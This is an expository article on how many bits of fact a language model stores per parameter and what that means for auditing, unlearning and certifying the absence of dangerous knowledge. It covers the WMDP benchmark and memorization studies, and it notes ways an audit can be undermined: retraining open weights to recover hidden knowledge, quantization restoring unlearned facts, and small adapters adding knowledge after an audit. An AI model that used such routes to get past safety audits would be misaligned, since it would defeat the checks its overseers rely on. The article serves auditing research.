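# Knowledge density per parameter and what it means for auditing dangerous knowledge

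## What a model stores and what an auditor must show

Knowledge density per parameter is the amount of information a language model stores divided by its number of parameters, the adjustable values that hold the information. It is measured in bits per parameter. A language model is a program that continues text by assigning a probability to every word or word fragment that could come next. Density interests people who audit models for dangerous knowledge because a common argument is that dense storage makes it impossible to ever show that a model lacks a given piece of knowledge.

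### Parameters, training and facts

A parameter, or weight, is one of the numbers in the long chain of multiplications and additions that turns the input text into those probabilities. A small research model may have a million of them, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b has around 120 billion. None of them is labeled. Before training, the weights are random and the output is gibberish. Training runs text through the model, compares the predicted probabilities with the word that comes next, and adjusts the weights to make that word slightly more probable, repeating these steps a great many times.

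A model acquires facts by learning to predict its training text. Suppose that text contains the sentence "Anya Briar Forger was born on October 2, 1996." General familiarity with English is enough to predict that a month follows "born on", but to predict October, the weights must link this name to this date. Training adjusts the weights until they do. Each appearance of the fact during training, in any wording, counts as one exposure.

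The sentence comes from a set of invented biographies that Allen-Zhu and Li (2024) used to measure storage in *Physics of Language Models*. They write a fact as a triple of name, attribute and value, such as (Anya Forger, birthday, 10/2/1996) or (USA, capital, Washington D.C.). They drew the triples at random, turned them into English with sentence templates, and trained models from scratch on only that text. A model cannot infer a randomly drawn birthday, so if it gives the right one it must have stored it, and the experimenters know exactly how much there was to store. They score only the words that carry the fact, so a stock phrase about receiving "mentorship and guidance from faculty members" adds nothing to the count, however well the model predicts it. Allen-Zhu and Li acknowledge that triples cover only a restricted part of human knowledge, which is hard to divide into pieces.

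### Bits, entropy and mutual information

One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. The answer to a question with four equally likely options carries 2 bits, because two yes-or-no questions are enough to pick out one of the four. In general, a choice among $n$ equally likely possibilities carries $\log_2 n$ bits. A founding year that is equally likely to be any year in a 500-year range carries $\log_2 500$, or about 9 bits.

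Each invented person accounts for 47.6 bits of information, not counting the name. About 16 of these come from the birth date (12 months, 28 days, 200 possible years) and about 8 from the employer (263 companies). Gender, birth city, university and major make up the rest. Each biography also gives the city where the person works, but this adds nothing to the total because everyone works at their employer's headquarters. If the weights hold each person's employer and a single list of headquarters, they don't need to store the working city separately for each person.

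Possibilities are often not equally likely, and entropy extends the count to those cases. It is the average information in an answer:

$$H(X) = -\sum_x p(x)\log_2 p(x)$$

The answer to a four-option question carries at most 2 bits, which it reaches when each option is equally likely to be correct. If the correct option were A in 70% of cases and B, C or D in 10% each, the answer would carry about 1.36 bits. A four-option question about that founding year therefore tests at most 2 of its 9 bits, and if the options lie far apart, a model that stores only the right half-century will still answer correctly.

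The mutual information between $X$ and $Y$ is the amount by which learning $Y$ reduces the entropy of $X$: $I(X;Y) = H(X) - H(X \mid Y)$. In the earlier four-option question, a hint that rules out two wrong options reduces the answer's entropy from 2 bits to 1, so the hint and the answer share 1 bit. An unrelated hint, such as one about the weather, shares none. The same formula, with a model's weights in place of the hint, measures how much information the weights contain about a fact.

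### Quantization and unlearning

Quantization rounds each weight to one of a smaller set of values so that it can be stored in fewer bits, for example 8 or 4 instead of the 16 used in training. This shrinks the model and limits its knowledge density, since an 8-bit weight can hold at most 8 bits of information.

Unlearning changes a trained model so that it no longer has, or no longer shows, chosen knowledge. It typically uses a forget set, the data to erase, and a retain set, the data to preserve.

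The "or" in that definition is a problem. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, point out that researchers have used "unlearning" both for removing information from the weights and for making it harder to reach. Knowledge that is only hidden is still in the weights, so someone else may be able to extract it.

### Facts and procedures

Factual knowledge, such as birthdays and capitals, consists of associations that a model must store because it cannot work them out from anything else it holds. Procedural knowledge is knowing a method that applies to many inputs. A model that can add does not need to store the sum of every pair of seven-digit numbers. Triples suit facts well, and 47.6 bits per person is a meaningful figure, but there is no equally natural way to measure how many bits a method of addition takes up.

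Dangerous knowledge means facts and procedures that would materially help someone cause mass harm. Some of what an attacker would need may not exist as text. *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* (Ho and Berg, 2025) discusses the view that the real obstacle in biology is tacit knowledge, which is hard to put into words and is partly learned through hands-on work. Ho and Berg think skeptics who hold this view somewhat overstate the importance of physical skill, but written tests generally miss it.

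### The WMDP benchmark

Publishing a test of dangerous knowledge would itself be hazardous, so auditors usually use a stand-in, the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark (WMDP), from Li, Pan and colleagues' *The WMDP Benchmark* (2024). It has 3,668 four-option questions: 1,273 on biosecurity, 1,987 on cybersecurity and 408 on chemistry. (The Center for AI Safety's launch announcement, also titled *The WMDP Benchmark*, gives an earlier count of 4,157.) Academics and technical consultants wrote the questions based on models of how an attacker might proceed, and at least two experts from different organizations checked each one. The set cost over $200,000 to develop.

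Li and colleagues sort knowledge into three levels of hazard. Green is ordinary science that a model should keep, such as the fact that ransomware is a type of malware. Red is information that would directly enable an attack. All the benchmark's questions come from the yellow level in between, which includes expert virology and the reverse engineering of software. Each question covers a precursor to something red (research that leads up to it), a neighbor (a nearby topic in the same field) or a component (such as one part of a cyberweapon). Li and colleagues assume that a model without the yellow knowledge will also lack the red.

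There is some evidence that the public questions track more sensitive ones. During development, the experts set aside 122 biosecurity questions as too sensitive to publish. Li and colleagues later tested models on this private set and found accuracy similar to that on the public questions, both before and after unlearning. But the private questions are quiz questions from the same project, so the result is weaker evidence of whether a model could help anyone carry out a plan.

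Scores therefore need careful reading. According to Li and colleagues, a model with a low score likely lacks the knowledge needed to help with malicious use, but one with a high score may still be unable to combine what it knows into a working sequence of steps. Ho and Berg interpret the scores the same way but are more critical of the questions, many of which they think resemble a science quiz. However, capable models now rarely score low unless someone has modified them to do so. *Code World Model Preparedness Report*, a 2026 safety assessment of a coding model, compares four open models. They score 78% to 86% on the biology questions and 65% to 77% on the chemistry questions, compared with 25% for guessing.

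Part of a high score may also have little to do with knowledge of the subject. *Deep Ignorance*, a 2025 study of filtering training data, gave three models the answer options from the biology set without the questions. All three picked the right option for 405 of the 1,273 questions, or 32%. A model that got those 405 right and guessed blindly at the other 868 would score about 49%, so an auditor who assumes that an ignorant model scores 25% will misjudge some models. The study keeps the 868 as a more robust subset.

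WMDP also mixes facts with skills. Nearly 600 of the cybersecurity questions require the model to review a function in a program or analyze network data, which takes reasoning. Deeb and Roger found the original set unsuitable for their test of unlearning, partly because of these skill-based questions and partly because several questions rely on the same information, so they made a trimmed version.

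Developers still use the benchmark. xAI includes it in the model card for Grok 4.6, alongside tests of practical laboratory knowledge. *Beam Model Technical Report*, published by another developer in 2026, uses the chemistry questions and warns that the test does not measure whether a model would give hazardous help in conversation or could apply its knowledge to a multi-step task.

### What the auditor has to do

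An auditor here is anyone who has to vouch for what a model stores, whether the developer's safety staff, a government institute or an outside evaluator. The auditor has to find dangerous knowledge, remove it, and show that it is absent.

Finding a piece of knowledge means establishing that the model's weights encode it. One correct answer can be enough to show this, if nobody could have guessed it. A failed attempt is much weaker evidence that the knowledge is absent, because a model can encode a fact without producing it when asked. The model may have been trained to refuse such questions, or the auditor may have used the wrong wording.

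Removing knowledge from a model means changing the model so that the knowledge is gone and everything else still works. Goel, Ritter and Gurevych (2026), in *Auditing Language Model Unlearning via Information Decomposition*, distinguish two approaches. Exact unlearning retrains the model from scratch without the unwanted data, which is infeasible for large models. Approximate unlearning adjusts the existing model's weights, which is practical but comes with no formal guarantee. They object that most approximate methods include no check that any unlearning took place, and they treat this check as a separate task.

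Showing absence is a claim about everything that anyone might ever try. Deeb and Roger give it an exact form, using the question of whether the World Health Organization dates from 1948 or 1949. (It was 1948.) Imagine that history had gone the other way, so that the training text said 1949. If unlearning has truly removed the fact, the weights it leaves behind should not be predictably different in the two cases. Write $Y$ for the answer, $\theta$ for the weights after training and $U(\theta)$ for the weights after unlearning. The fact is gone if and only if

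$$I(U(\theta); Y) = 0$$

The definition applies only to questions that are practically impossible to guess, because general knowledge can rule out some answers, such as a founding date a million years ago. It also depends on what would have happened in a different history. The auditor has only one model, trained in the actual history, so any real test has to estimate the quantity indirectly.

How much an auditor needs to show that knowledge is absent, not just hidden, depends on who holds the weights. A company that runs a model on its own servers can filter its inputs and outputs, watch for misuse and withdraw it. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) explains why these measures don't work for open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. Users can switch off the filters and retrain the model to undo its safeguards, and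 the developer can't recall the copies. Anyone willing to retrain such a model can therefore get at knowledge that is only hidden in it.

### The argument from density

The pessimistic argument about all three tasks starts from how networks store what they learn. It has five numbered premises, and the last is meant to follow from the others.

1. **Weights hold a great deal in little space.** Allen-Zhu and Li measured about 2 bits of fact per parameter and concluded that knowledge must be "very compactly stored".
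2. **They do so by overlap.** A network represents more features of its input than it has dimensions, by letting their directions overlap (researchers call this superposition), so a given weight serves many facts at once.
3. **Overlap hides knowledge from search.** If a fact has no place of its own, an auditor has nowhere in particular to look, and a fact that no question happens to draw out can go unnoticed.
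4. **Overlap ties harmful knowledge to harmless.** Any change to the weights that carry one will disturb the other. When Li and colleagues unlearned hazardous biology and cybersecurity, their method also took out introductory virology and computer security. Casper and colleagues give offensive hacking and defensive cybersecurity as an example of closely intertwined abilities.
5. **Therefore absence cannot be certified.** Search cannot cover everything the weights might hold, and removal either leaves something behind or does more damage than anyone will accept, so no auditor can honestly sign a statement that the knowledge is gone.

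The argument uses density, the number of bits per parameter, only in the step from premise 1 to premise 2. Premises 3 and 4 start from overlap instead.

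## How many bits of fact a parameter can hold

The argument's first premise, that weights store a lot of knowledge in little space, comes from Allen-Zhu and Li's figure of 2 bits per parameter. That was the most their models stored, after long training on clean data. Other researchers have since reported figures from below 1 to above 150, mostly because they trained under different conditions or counted different things.

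### Scoring a model on invented biographies

Allen-Zhu and Li measure what a model has stored using the probability it gives to the correct answer. Accuracy would be a crude measure, because a model that has narrowed a person's birth city from 200 candidates to two still picks the wrong one half the time, even though it holds most of the information.

The six attributes that make up a person's 47.6 bits have $S_0$ possible combinations, so a blind guess has a 1 in $S_0$ chance of being right. A model that gives the correct combination a probability of $q$ improves on a blind guess by $\log_2(qS_0)$ bits. The improvement is 47.6 bits if the model is certain of the right answer ($q = 1$), 46.6 bits if $q = 1/2$, and zero if the model guesses blindly ($q = 1/S_0$).

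The model also has to learn which names are in the data set. A data set of $N$ people uses $N$ of the experiment's $N_0$ = 160 million possible names. A model that has learned the list gives each of those names a probability of 1 in $N$ when a new biography begins, instead of 1 in 160 million. Learning the list therefore counts as $\log_2(N_0/N)$ bits of knowledge per person.

Training software reports loss, the negative natural logarithm of the probability, so Allen-Zhu and Li write their ratio in terms of losses. For a model with $P$ parameters it comes to

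$$R = \frac{N}{P}\left(\log_2 N_0 + \log_2 S_0 - \frac{p_1 + p_2}{\ln 2}\right)$$

where $p_1$ is the average loss on a name and $p_2$ the average loss on a person's attributes. Dividing by $\ln 2$ converts the losses to bits.

With a million people, each name carries $\log_2 160$, or about 7.3 bits. Adding the 47.6 bits of attributes gives 54.9 bits per person, or about 55 million bits in all. At 2 bits per parameter, a model needs about 27 million parameters to hold them.

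The weights must contain at least this much, as we can show by counting. If each of $P$ weights takes $k$ bits to write down, the model has at most $2^{kP}$ possible settings. Suppose the training data could have been any of $2^B$ equally likely data sets, and the trained model can always reproduce the one it was trained on. Then it needs a different setting for each data set, so $kP$ must be at least $B$. Allen-Zhu and Li prove a version that also covers models that are only partly right. The argument requires random data, because a programmer could write the answers for one fixed data set into the program and need no weights.

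They trained models of 1 million to 500 million parameters, similar in design to OpenAI's GPT-2, on invented facts about sets of 10,000 to 10 million people. With 1,000 exposures to each fact, the best models reached at least 2 bits per parameter at every scale, and none exceeded 2.3. When the data held no more than 1.8 bits per parameter, the models learned nearly all of it. Capacity was about the same in deep, narrow networks as in shallow, wide ones, and making the invented attributes longer or more varied did not change it.

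From a capacity of two bits per parameter, Allen-Zhu and Li predict that a model with 7 billion parameters can store 14 billion bits, which they estimate is more than English Wikipedia and English textbooks contain together. Their largest model was much smaller than that. One of their bigger runs took eight and a half days on 64 GPUs, and they saw no need to go further.

Auditors also need to know whether a model can use its stored facts to answer questions or only to recite a biography. Allen-Zhu and Li trained their models further to answer questions about half of the people, then tested them on the other half. The models could recall nearly everything they could recite, though accuracy was 1.2 times lower in models filled to capacity. This depended on varied wording in the training text. When each person had only one biography, written in fixed phrases, the models stored only slightly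 less, but the same researchers had earlier found that almost none of it could be retrieved by asking questions. Two models can therefore store the same facts at nearly the same density even if only one can recall them when asked.

### Exposure, junk and idle parameters

Cutting the number of exposures to each fact from 1,000 to 100 halves capacity from about 2 bits per parameter to about 1. A single pass through the training data can include many exposures to the same fact. Allen-Zhu and Li suggest that one pass through a large crawl of the web might show a model the capital of the United States a million times. An obscure laboratory detail might appear on only a handful of pages, so specialist knowledge is more likely to fall at the low end of this range.

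At 100 exposures, models built like GPT-2 stored up to 1.3 times as much as those built like LLaMA and Mistral, two families of open-weight models. Allen-Zhu and Li traced the gap to a type of layer in the LLaMA and Mistral designs that learns more slowly. At 1,000 exposures, the gap nearly disappeared.

Useless text in the training data does more damage. In one experiment, only an eighth of the text described people the models were supposed to learn. The rest was biographies drawn from a pool of 100 million other invented people, most of whom never appeared, so the models learned practically nothing about them. Yet compared with training on 100 exposures and no junk, capacity for the useful facts was lower by a factor of 20 at 100 exposures, 3 at 300, and 1.3 at 1,000, so longer training recovered most of the loss. Junk that repeated biographies of the same 1,000 people did no harm.

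When Allen-Zhu and Li put a special marker at the start of every useful passage, the loss at 100 exposures shrank from a factor of 20 to a factor of 2, and at 300 exposures it vanished. The models learned from the data alone that text after the marker was worth storing. A web address at the top of each page could presumably have the same effect in ordinary training data. If so, a model may store more of a technical paper from a recognizable journal site than of the same paper pasted into an anonymous forum.

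These results make it hard to apply the 2-bit figure to any one topic in a real model. The figure describes a model filled to capacity with facts that each appeared 1,000 times in training, with no junk data mixed in. In real training data, some facts appear far more often than others, and most of the data is closer to the junk.

Many current models are mixtures of experts, which contain many alternative sub-networks and use only a few of them for each word. An auditor estimating such a model's capacity should count every parameter in the file, including those idle at any moment. Allen-Zhu and Li built models with 32 experts per layer that used 8.8% of their parameters at a time. Counting all parameters, these models stored only 1.3 times less per parameter than ordinary models after 1,000 exposures to each fact, and 1.5 times less after 100. *Saying, Not Knowing* (2026), a study of whether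 small compressed models can still define rare words, also concludes that knowledge depends on the parameters a model stores rather than those it uses at any moment, though its evidence is weak because it comes from only two mixture-of-experts models.

Allen-Zhu and Li also offer a little evidence about where models store facts. The transformer, the network design behind nearly all current language models, alternates attention layers, which carry information between words, with MLP layers, which process each word separately. Models with no MLP layers still stored close to 2 bits per remaining parameter, given 1,000 exposures, although many researchers had thought facts were stored in the MLP layers. In models near their limit, removing the last of $L$ layers could destroy much more than $1/L$ of the knowledge, which they compare to "a safe with combination locks". They mention the layer-removal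 experiment only briefly and omit the details, so it is weak evidence.

### Rounding the weights

If a 16-bit weight holds 2 bits of fact, most of its precision must be used for something else or not used at all. Allen-Zhu and Li tested this by quantizing trained models. Rounding the weights to 8 bits had a negligible effect on capacity, but rounding to 4 bits reduced it to about 0.7 bits per parameter. They concluded that the models reach at least a quarter of the theoretical maximum, because each 8-bit weight holds 2 bits of fact.

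They suspected that models trained at low precision from the start would do better at 4 bits. In *Linger and Lose*, Paudel and Sheshappanavar (2026) tested this on the same kind of biographies. The table gives their results in bits of fact per parameter for models of about 27 million parameters. Each range in the middle column covers several rounding methods, and each range in the right-hand column covers two training schedules.

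| Precision of each weight | Rounded after training | Trained at that precision |
|---|---|---|
| 16 bits | (no rounding) | 1.64–1.72 |
| 8 bits | 1.67–1.71 | 1.59–1.68 |
| 4 bits | 0.12–0.17 | 1.00–1.23 |
| 3 bits | 0 | 0.55–0.90 |
| Three possible values | 0 | 0.16–0.41 |

The 8-bit result agrees with Allen-Zhu and Li's. At 4 bits, rounding after training did far more damage than the earlier figure of 0.7 would lead us to expect. Paudel and Sheshappanavar used small models and deliberately trained them on more facts than they could store, and a model that full may have less spare capacity to absorb rounding errors. Training at low precision helped a great deal, and a 4-bit model trained that way kept more than half of what the 16-bit one stored.

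These losses barely showed up in ordinary measures of quality. At sizes up to 27 million parameters, the models whose weights had only three possible values did 1.4 to 1.6 times worse on perplexity, a standard measure of how well a model predicts text. At 27 million parameters, their measured capacity under one of the two schedules was one-eleventh of the 16-bit model's. Part of this drop may come from the way capacity is scored. Paudel and Sheshappanavar traced the sharpest falls to the birth month, which the models never learned to predict, and found that other predictions hardly changed. They leave open how much of the measured drop is lost knowledge.

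The 8-bit row matters most to an auditor, because a copy half the size of the original can hold all the same facts. A 4-bit copy isn't necessarily safe either, because rounding can also restore knowledge that unlearning seemed to have erased.

### Random strings and the figure of 3.6 bits

In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) tried to measure everything a model retains about its training text, not just facts. This is difficult because a model can produce a training example without having memorized it. For example, if the training text includes the value of $2^{100}$, a model that can multiply can calculate it.

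They therefore divide what a model has learned into two parts. Generalization is information about the process that produces the data, such as the rules of arithmetic or English grammar. Unintended memorization is information about the particular data set beyond that. If $X$ is the data, $\Theta$ the true process behind it and $\hat\Theta$ the trained model, then

$$\text{unintended memorization} = H(X \mid \Theta) - H(X \mid \Theta, \hat\Theta)$$

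This is the amount by which the trained model reduces the uncertainty about the data for someone who already knows the general rules.

In practice, Morris and colleagues measure memorization by compression. A model that predicts a text well can also compress it, because text to which the model gives probability $p$ can be stored in about $-\log_2 p$ bits. If a trained model compresses a passage further than a reference model that captures only the general rules, they count the difference as memorization.

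Random data has no patterns to generalize from, so a model can only memorize it. Morris and colleagues trained models on strings of 64 tokens (words or word fragments), choosing each token at random from a set of 2,048. Each token therefore carries 11 bits, and each string carries 704. If a model compresses a string to 100 bits, it must have memorized the other 604.

Researchers trained models of roughly 100,000 to 20 million parameters on increasingly large sets of strings. The models memorized small sets completely. With larger sets, the total memorized rose to a plateau roughly proportional to the number of parameters. A model with 6.86 million parameters held about 25 million bits, or 3 megabytes. The average was 3.51 bits per parameter in 16-bit training, although individual models ranged from 2.9 to 3.9, and a line fitted through them gave 3.64. The usual figure of 3.6 comes from these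 results. Training in 32-bit precision doubled the size of each weight but raised the average by only 9%, to 3.83.

Once the data exceed a model's capacity, what the model memorizes depends on whether the data contain patterns it can generalize. Random strings contain none, so the total amount memorized stays flat and the model memorizes less of each string as more are added. With web text, memorization rises until the model is full and then falls, as general patterns replace details of particular passages. Predictions on unseen text get worse as the data approach capacity and improve once they exceed it. One explanation is that a model without room to store passages separately has to use what they have in common.

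Morris and colleagues also tested whether training text can be extracted from models. Models trained on their largest deduplicated data sets completed training passages correctly no more often than unseen ones, so all the correct completions came from generalization. They also predict that for most modern models, which are trained on far more text than they could store, nobody can tell from the loss whether an average passage was in the training data.

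Models memorize some passages much better than the average one, and these exceptions matter more to an auditor. The passages the models memorized best tended to have the rarest words. In one model of 20 million parameters, trained on more English text than it could memorize, 17 of the 20 most memorized passages included text in other languages. The model could reproduce one Japanese passage in full when given only the first token. A model may likewise memorize a document full of unusual technical terms better than the average web page. So even when a model has too much training data to memorize, an auditor can't safely assume that it hasn't memorized particular documents.

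### Why 2 and 3.6 measure different things

The two figures aren't directly comparable, because the experiments behind them gave the models different tasks. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026), which uses factual questions to estimate the size of models whose developers don't disclose it, nevertheless combines them into a range of 2 to 4 bits per parameter.

Morris and colleagues count every bit of every token, including strings that the model has only partly learned. Reproducing a random string is also easier than recalling a birthday. The string's tokens always come in the same order, while the model has to produce the birthday whenever the name appears, in any of dozens of sentence patterns and wherever the sentence falls in the biography. The biography models also have to learn those patterns and the names of 300 universities, none of which counts toward the 2 bits.

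The models also trained for very different lengths of time. About 36,000 random strings are enough to fill the 6.86-million-parameter model. At the stated batch size and number of steps, that model would train on each string more than 50,000 times, compared with 1,000 times for each biography.

Two bits per parameter is therefore the better estimate of how much factual knowledge a user could retrieve by asking, and 3.6 bits is the better estimate of the raw capacity a model might use to store passages word for word. For a model with 7 billion parameters, these come to 14 billion and about 25 billion bits. Both are lower bounds on what the weights could hold, because a different training method might store more in them.

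### Small add-on adapters

Many people who adapt an open-weight model publish an adapter instead of a full copy. An adapter is a small file of extra weights that works only on top of the original model. The most common kind, LoRA, leaves each large table of weights unchanged and adds the product of two thin ones. For a 4,000 by 4,000 table, which has 16 million weights, a LoRA adapter of rank 16 adds two 4,000 by 16 tables, or 128,000 weights in total.

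Tan, Du and Feng (2026) applied the random-string method to LoRA adapters in *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* On a base model of 2.2 million parameters, the adapters stored 2.0 to 3.4 bits per trainable parameter. When they retrained all of the model's weights instead, it stored 3.95 bits per parameter, close to what Morris and colleagues found in 32-bit training. The lowest-rank adapters on Qwen2.5 language models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters stored 2.0 to 2.5 bits per trainable parameter, but these figures were still rising when training stopped.

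An adapter's placement mattered as well as its size. On the small base model, adapters attached to the MLP layers stored 1.5 times as much as equally large ones attached to the attention layers, and on the smaller Qwen2.5 model they stored more than four times as much. This seems to conflict with Allen-Zhu and Li's finding that attention layers store facts perfectly well, but they trained every weight from the start, while an adapter has to work through a frozen network. Surprisingly, an adapter on a model with random weights stored slightly more than one on a trained model, once Tan and colleagues let it adjust the overall scale of the outputs.

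A rank-16 adapter for a model of 7 billion parameters has about 40 million weights of its own and could hold an estimated 80 million bits, or 10 megabytes, of facts. Someone could add that much to an open-weight model after an audit, using a download smaller than most phone apps, so the audit covers only the file that the auditor examined.

Tan and colleagues also planted secrets in ordinary training examples, each a random eight-digit number carrying about 26 bits. Adapters held an average of 4.5 of those bits after 3 exposures, 18.9 after 12, and 23.8 after 48. These adapters had room for millions of bits, and the secrets needed about a thousand. Filling a model with facts takes roughly 1,000 exposures, but a model with spare capacity can store a single fact after fewer than 50. A fact's rarity in the training data is therefore weak evidence that the model lacks it.

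The type of training also mattered. The adapter stored the secrets when it was trained on the correct answers. When it was instead rewarded for generating correct answers itself, it stored none of the secrets, because it almost never guessed one and so received no reward.

### Whether 2 bits is a limit

The counting argument allows a 16-bit weight to hold up to 16 bits, well above 2. If real networks could store far more than 2 bits per parameter, estimates of what a model can hold would be far too low.

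In *How Much Information Can We Fit Inside a Transformer?*, Basareh, Sanjay and colleagues (2026) trained transformers on random triples such as (Paris, capital of, France), stripped of any English. The model received one token for the subject and one for the relation, and had to predict the object. For each of 11 data sets, ranging from 45 to 49,920 facts, they searched for the narrowest single-layer model (the one using the fewest numbers to represent each token) that could learn every fact perfectly. They tuned the training settings heavily and allowed up to 40,000 exposures.

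The width required grew very slowly, roughly as

$$d \approx 2.76\,\ln(N + 80.6) - 10.1$$

for $N$ facts. A thousandfold increase in facts, from 45 to 49,920, took the width only from about 3 to 19. In a single-layer model the number of parameters outside the vocabulary grows with the square of the width, so it grows with the square of the logarithm of $N$, far more slowly than the facts themselves. Earlier experiments had found facts and parameters growing in proportion. Basareh and colleagues attribute the difference to short training and poor tuning in that work, and they suggest that language models may have much more capacity than people thought.

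The phrase "outside the vocabulary" matters a great deal here. A transformer starts by looking up each token in an embedding table, which has one row of adjustable numbers for every token it knows. Basareh and colleagues gave each entity its own token, so the table grew along with the facts. Their own breakdown shows the effect:

| Facts | Width | Share of parameters in the table | Bits per parameter outside the table | Bits per parameter overall |
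|---|---|---|---|---|
| 45 | 3.3 | 25% | 1.0 | 0.72 |
| 780 | 9.0 | 68% | 5.7 | 1.80 |
| 6,240 | 14.3 | 92% | 25.7 | 2.11 |
| 49,920 | 19.0 | 99% | 151.6 | 2.18 |

The facts carry 700,000 bits, and the largest model has about 4,600 parameters outside the table. Those parameters can't be holding the facts, because each would need to store 151.6 bits and even a 32-bit weight has room for only 32. Nearly all of the information must be in the table, whose rows training adjusts like any other weights. With the table included, the models hold 2.04 to 2.19 bits per parameter from 1,560 facts upward and show signs of leveling off there. On that count, the experiment confirms Allen-Zhu and Li's figure with a different kind of data.

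A second test by Basareh and colleagues supports this reading. They kept the number of facts at 9,216 but varied the number of entities and relations, which shrank the vocabulary by a factor of 48. As the table got smaller, the rest of the model had to grow, and the required width rose from 6 to about 45. Density hardly changed as storage moved from the table to the rest of the model. With 9,216 entities and one relation, their widths imply about 56,000 parameters at 2.2 bits each. With 96 entities and 96 relations, they imply about 34,000 parameters at 1.8 bits each, even though three quarters of the parameters are outside the table.

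A commercial language model has a fixed vocabulary and represents most names with several tokens, so its table doesn't grow with the number of facts, and new facts have to be stored in the rest of the network. Basareh and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't tested whether the logarithmic rule holds with a fixed table. Their largest model in this series had about 320,000 parameters, and there is no evidence that the rule extends to widths in the thousands.

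Their work does show that the 2-bit figure varies with the tuning, the kind of facts and the model design. When they tuned only the learning rate and batch size, as some earlier studies had, their models needed far more width for the same facts. Facts that followed from other facts took less space than random ones. A newer design, OLMo-3, memorized 6,240 facts at a width of 6, where the GPT-2 design needed 14. That is about 2.7 bits per parameter, even if OLMo-3 keeps separate tables for input and output.

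The experiment also narrows the possible explanations for the gap between 2 and 3.6 bits per parameter. These models had no English to learn and up to 40,000 exposures, yet the GPT-2 design still stopped near 2.2. Sentence patterns and short training therefore can't be the whole reason facts take more room than random strings. The stricter test may be part of it, because every fact had to be perfect, while Morris and colleagues gave credit for partly learned strings.

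Theoretical results seem to allow a much higher capacity. *On the Optimal Memorization Capacity of Transformers* (Kajitsuka and Sato, 2024) proves that a transformer can memorize the correct labels for $N$ inputs with a number of parameters that grows only as $\sqrt{N}$, apart from logarithmic factors, and that it needs at least about $\sqrt{N}$. By this result, a million yes-or-no labels would need something like a thousand parameters, while at 2 bits per parameter they would need half a million.

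Kajitsuka and Sato's construction uses fewer parameters by storing each one at higher precision. A million yes-or-no labels can occur in $2^{1{,}000{,}000}$ combinations, so by the counting argument the weights need about a million bits in total, however few weights there are. Kajitsuka and Sato note that each parameter in their construction needs about $\sqrt{N}$ bits for $N$ labels, and that the total matches the counting bound. For a million labels, that is about a thousand parameters of a thousand bits each. With weights fixed at 16 bits, the same labels need at least 62,500 parameters, and this minimum grows in proportion to the number of labels.

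The network in the proof is also unusual, since it is only 14 numbers wide and gets deeper as the data grow. The inputs must be clearly distinct from one another. The proof shows that suitable weights exist but gives no reason to think that ordinary training would find them. Including an embedding table, which the basic result leaves out, makes the parameter count also depend on vocabulary size.

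An auditor who wants a guaranteed ceiling can therefore rely only on the precision of the weights. A model with 7 billion 16-bit parameters can't hold more than 112 billion bits, which is eight times the estimate based on 2 bits per parameter. Publishing only an 8-bit version would halve that ceiling to 56 billion bits, probably without losing any facts.

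## Facts, skills and the room dangerous knowledge needs

An upper limit on how much knowledge a model can hold is useful to an auditor only alongside an estimate of how much room the dangerous knowledge would take up. Estimating this for facts is mostly counting, but there is no agreed way to do it for skills.

### Why a skill compresses and a fact does not

Division modulo a prime number shows the difference. In this kind of arithmetic, numbers wrap around when they reach the prime, as hours do on a clock. Modulo 7, for example, 3 divided by 5 is 2, because 2 times 5 is 10, which wraps around to 3. There are 12,656 possible division problems modulo 113.

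In *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, Song and Ye (2026) trained small transformers on half of these problems and tested them on the other half. If the answers were random, each would carry about 6.8 bits, and the 6,328 training answers would total about 43,000 bits. These transformers stored about 0.785 bits per parameter on random answers, so a model would need about 55,000 parameters to memorize the training half. But the smallest models that got nearly everything right, including the unseen problems, were slightly smaller than that, so they must have found something more compact than a table of answers.

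A programmer could write the rule in a few lines, so 43,000 bits is far more than it needs. Song and Ye did not measure the rule's size. With random answers there is no rule, so the only way to get them all right is to store each one. Birthdays and founding years are close to random.

A model can also memorize the answers to a task first and learn the rule behind them later, a delay known as grokking. In Song and Ye's experiments, memorization time depended on the fraction of the model's capacity that the data would fill. By their fitted curve, memorizing random answers takes about 3,100 passes through the data when the answers fill half the capacity, and 37 when they fill a tenth. Small models therefore tended to learn the rule before they could have memorized the answers, while larger ones often memorized first. An auditor who wants to know whether a large model has a skill needs to test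 it on problems it hasn't seen.

### Why skills have no bits-per-parameter figure

The obvious measure of a rule's size is the length of the shortest computer program that carries it out, called its Kolmogorov complexity. No general method can compute this length, and it varies with the programming language. The variation is negligible for a long program, but for a short rule it could be larger than the program's own length.

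A deeper problem is that the shortest-program measure ignores how much computation a program takes to run. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with AlphaZero, a system that learned to play a game from its rules, without human examples. The rules and the training algorithm are both short, and AlphaZero's skill came from the computation needed to turn them into a trained network. By the shortest-program measure, the network therefore contains very little information, even though it is large and plays better than any human.

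Finzi and colleagues propose epiplexity, a measure of the structure that a learner with limited computing power can extract from data. They estimate it roughly as the area between a model's loss curve during training and its final loss. Random passwords score close to zero because there is nothing to learn from them except the passwords themselves. However, the score depends on the learner's computing power. It also describes a whole data set, so it doesn't give the size of a particular skill inside a trained model.

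How much capacity a skill takes up probably also depends on what else the model can do. A model that already reads code and does arithmetic can reuse those abilities for a new task instead of learning them from scratch. So a figure such as "50,000 bits for this laboratory method" would mean little, even if someone could measure it.

### Obscure facts as a measure of size

If facts can't be compressed, how many a model can recall should depend on its size, however good its design. In *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, Bojie Li of Pine AI tested this with 1,400 questions that a model can't answer by reasoning. Typical questions ask for the founding year of an obscure museum, or for a little-known computer scientist's field and one piece of their work.

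The questions are divided into seven tiers of 200, based on which of six "landmark" models can answer them. The landmarks range from a model with 0.5 billion parameters to Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. A question belongs in tier 3, for example, if the third landmark gets it right and the second doesn't. Tier 7 contains questions that none of the landmarks could answer.

Bojie Li then tested 93 open-weight models with 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters. Accuracy rose by about 16 percentage points for each tenfold increase in size, and size explained 91% of the variation between models ($R^2 = 0.91$). His choice of questions probably improves this fit, because he dropped any that a smaller landmark model got right and a larger one got wrong.

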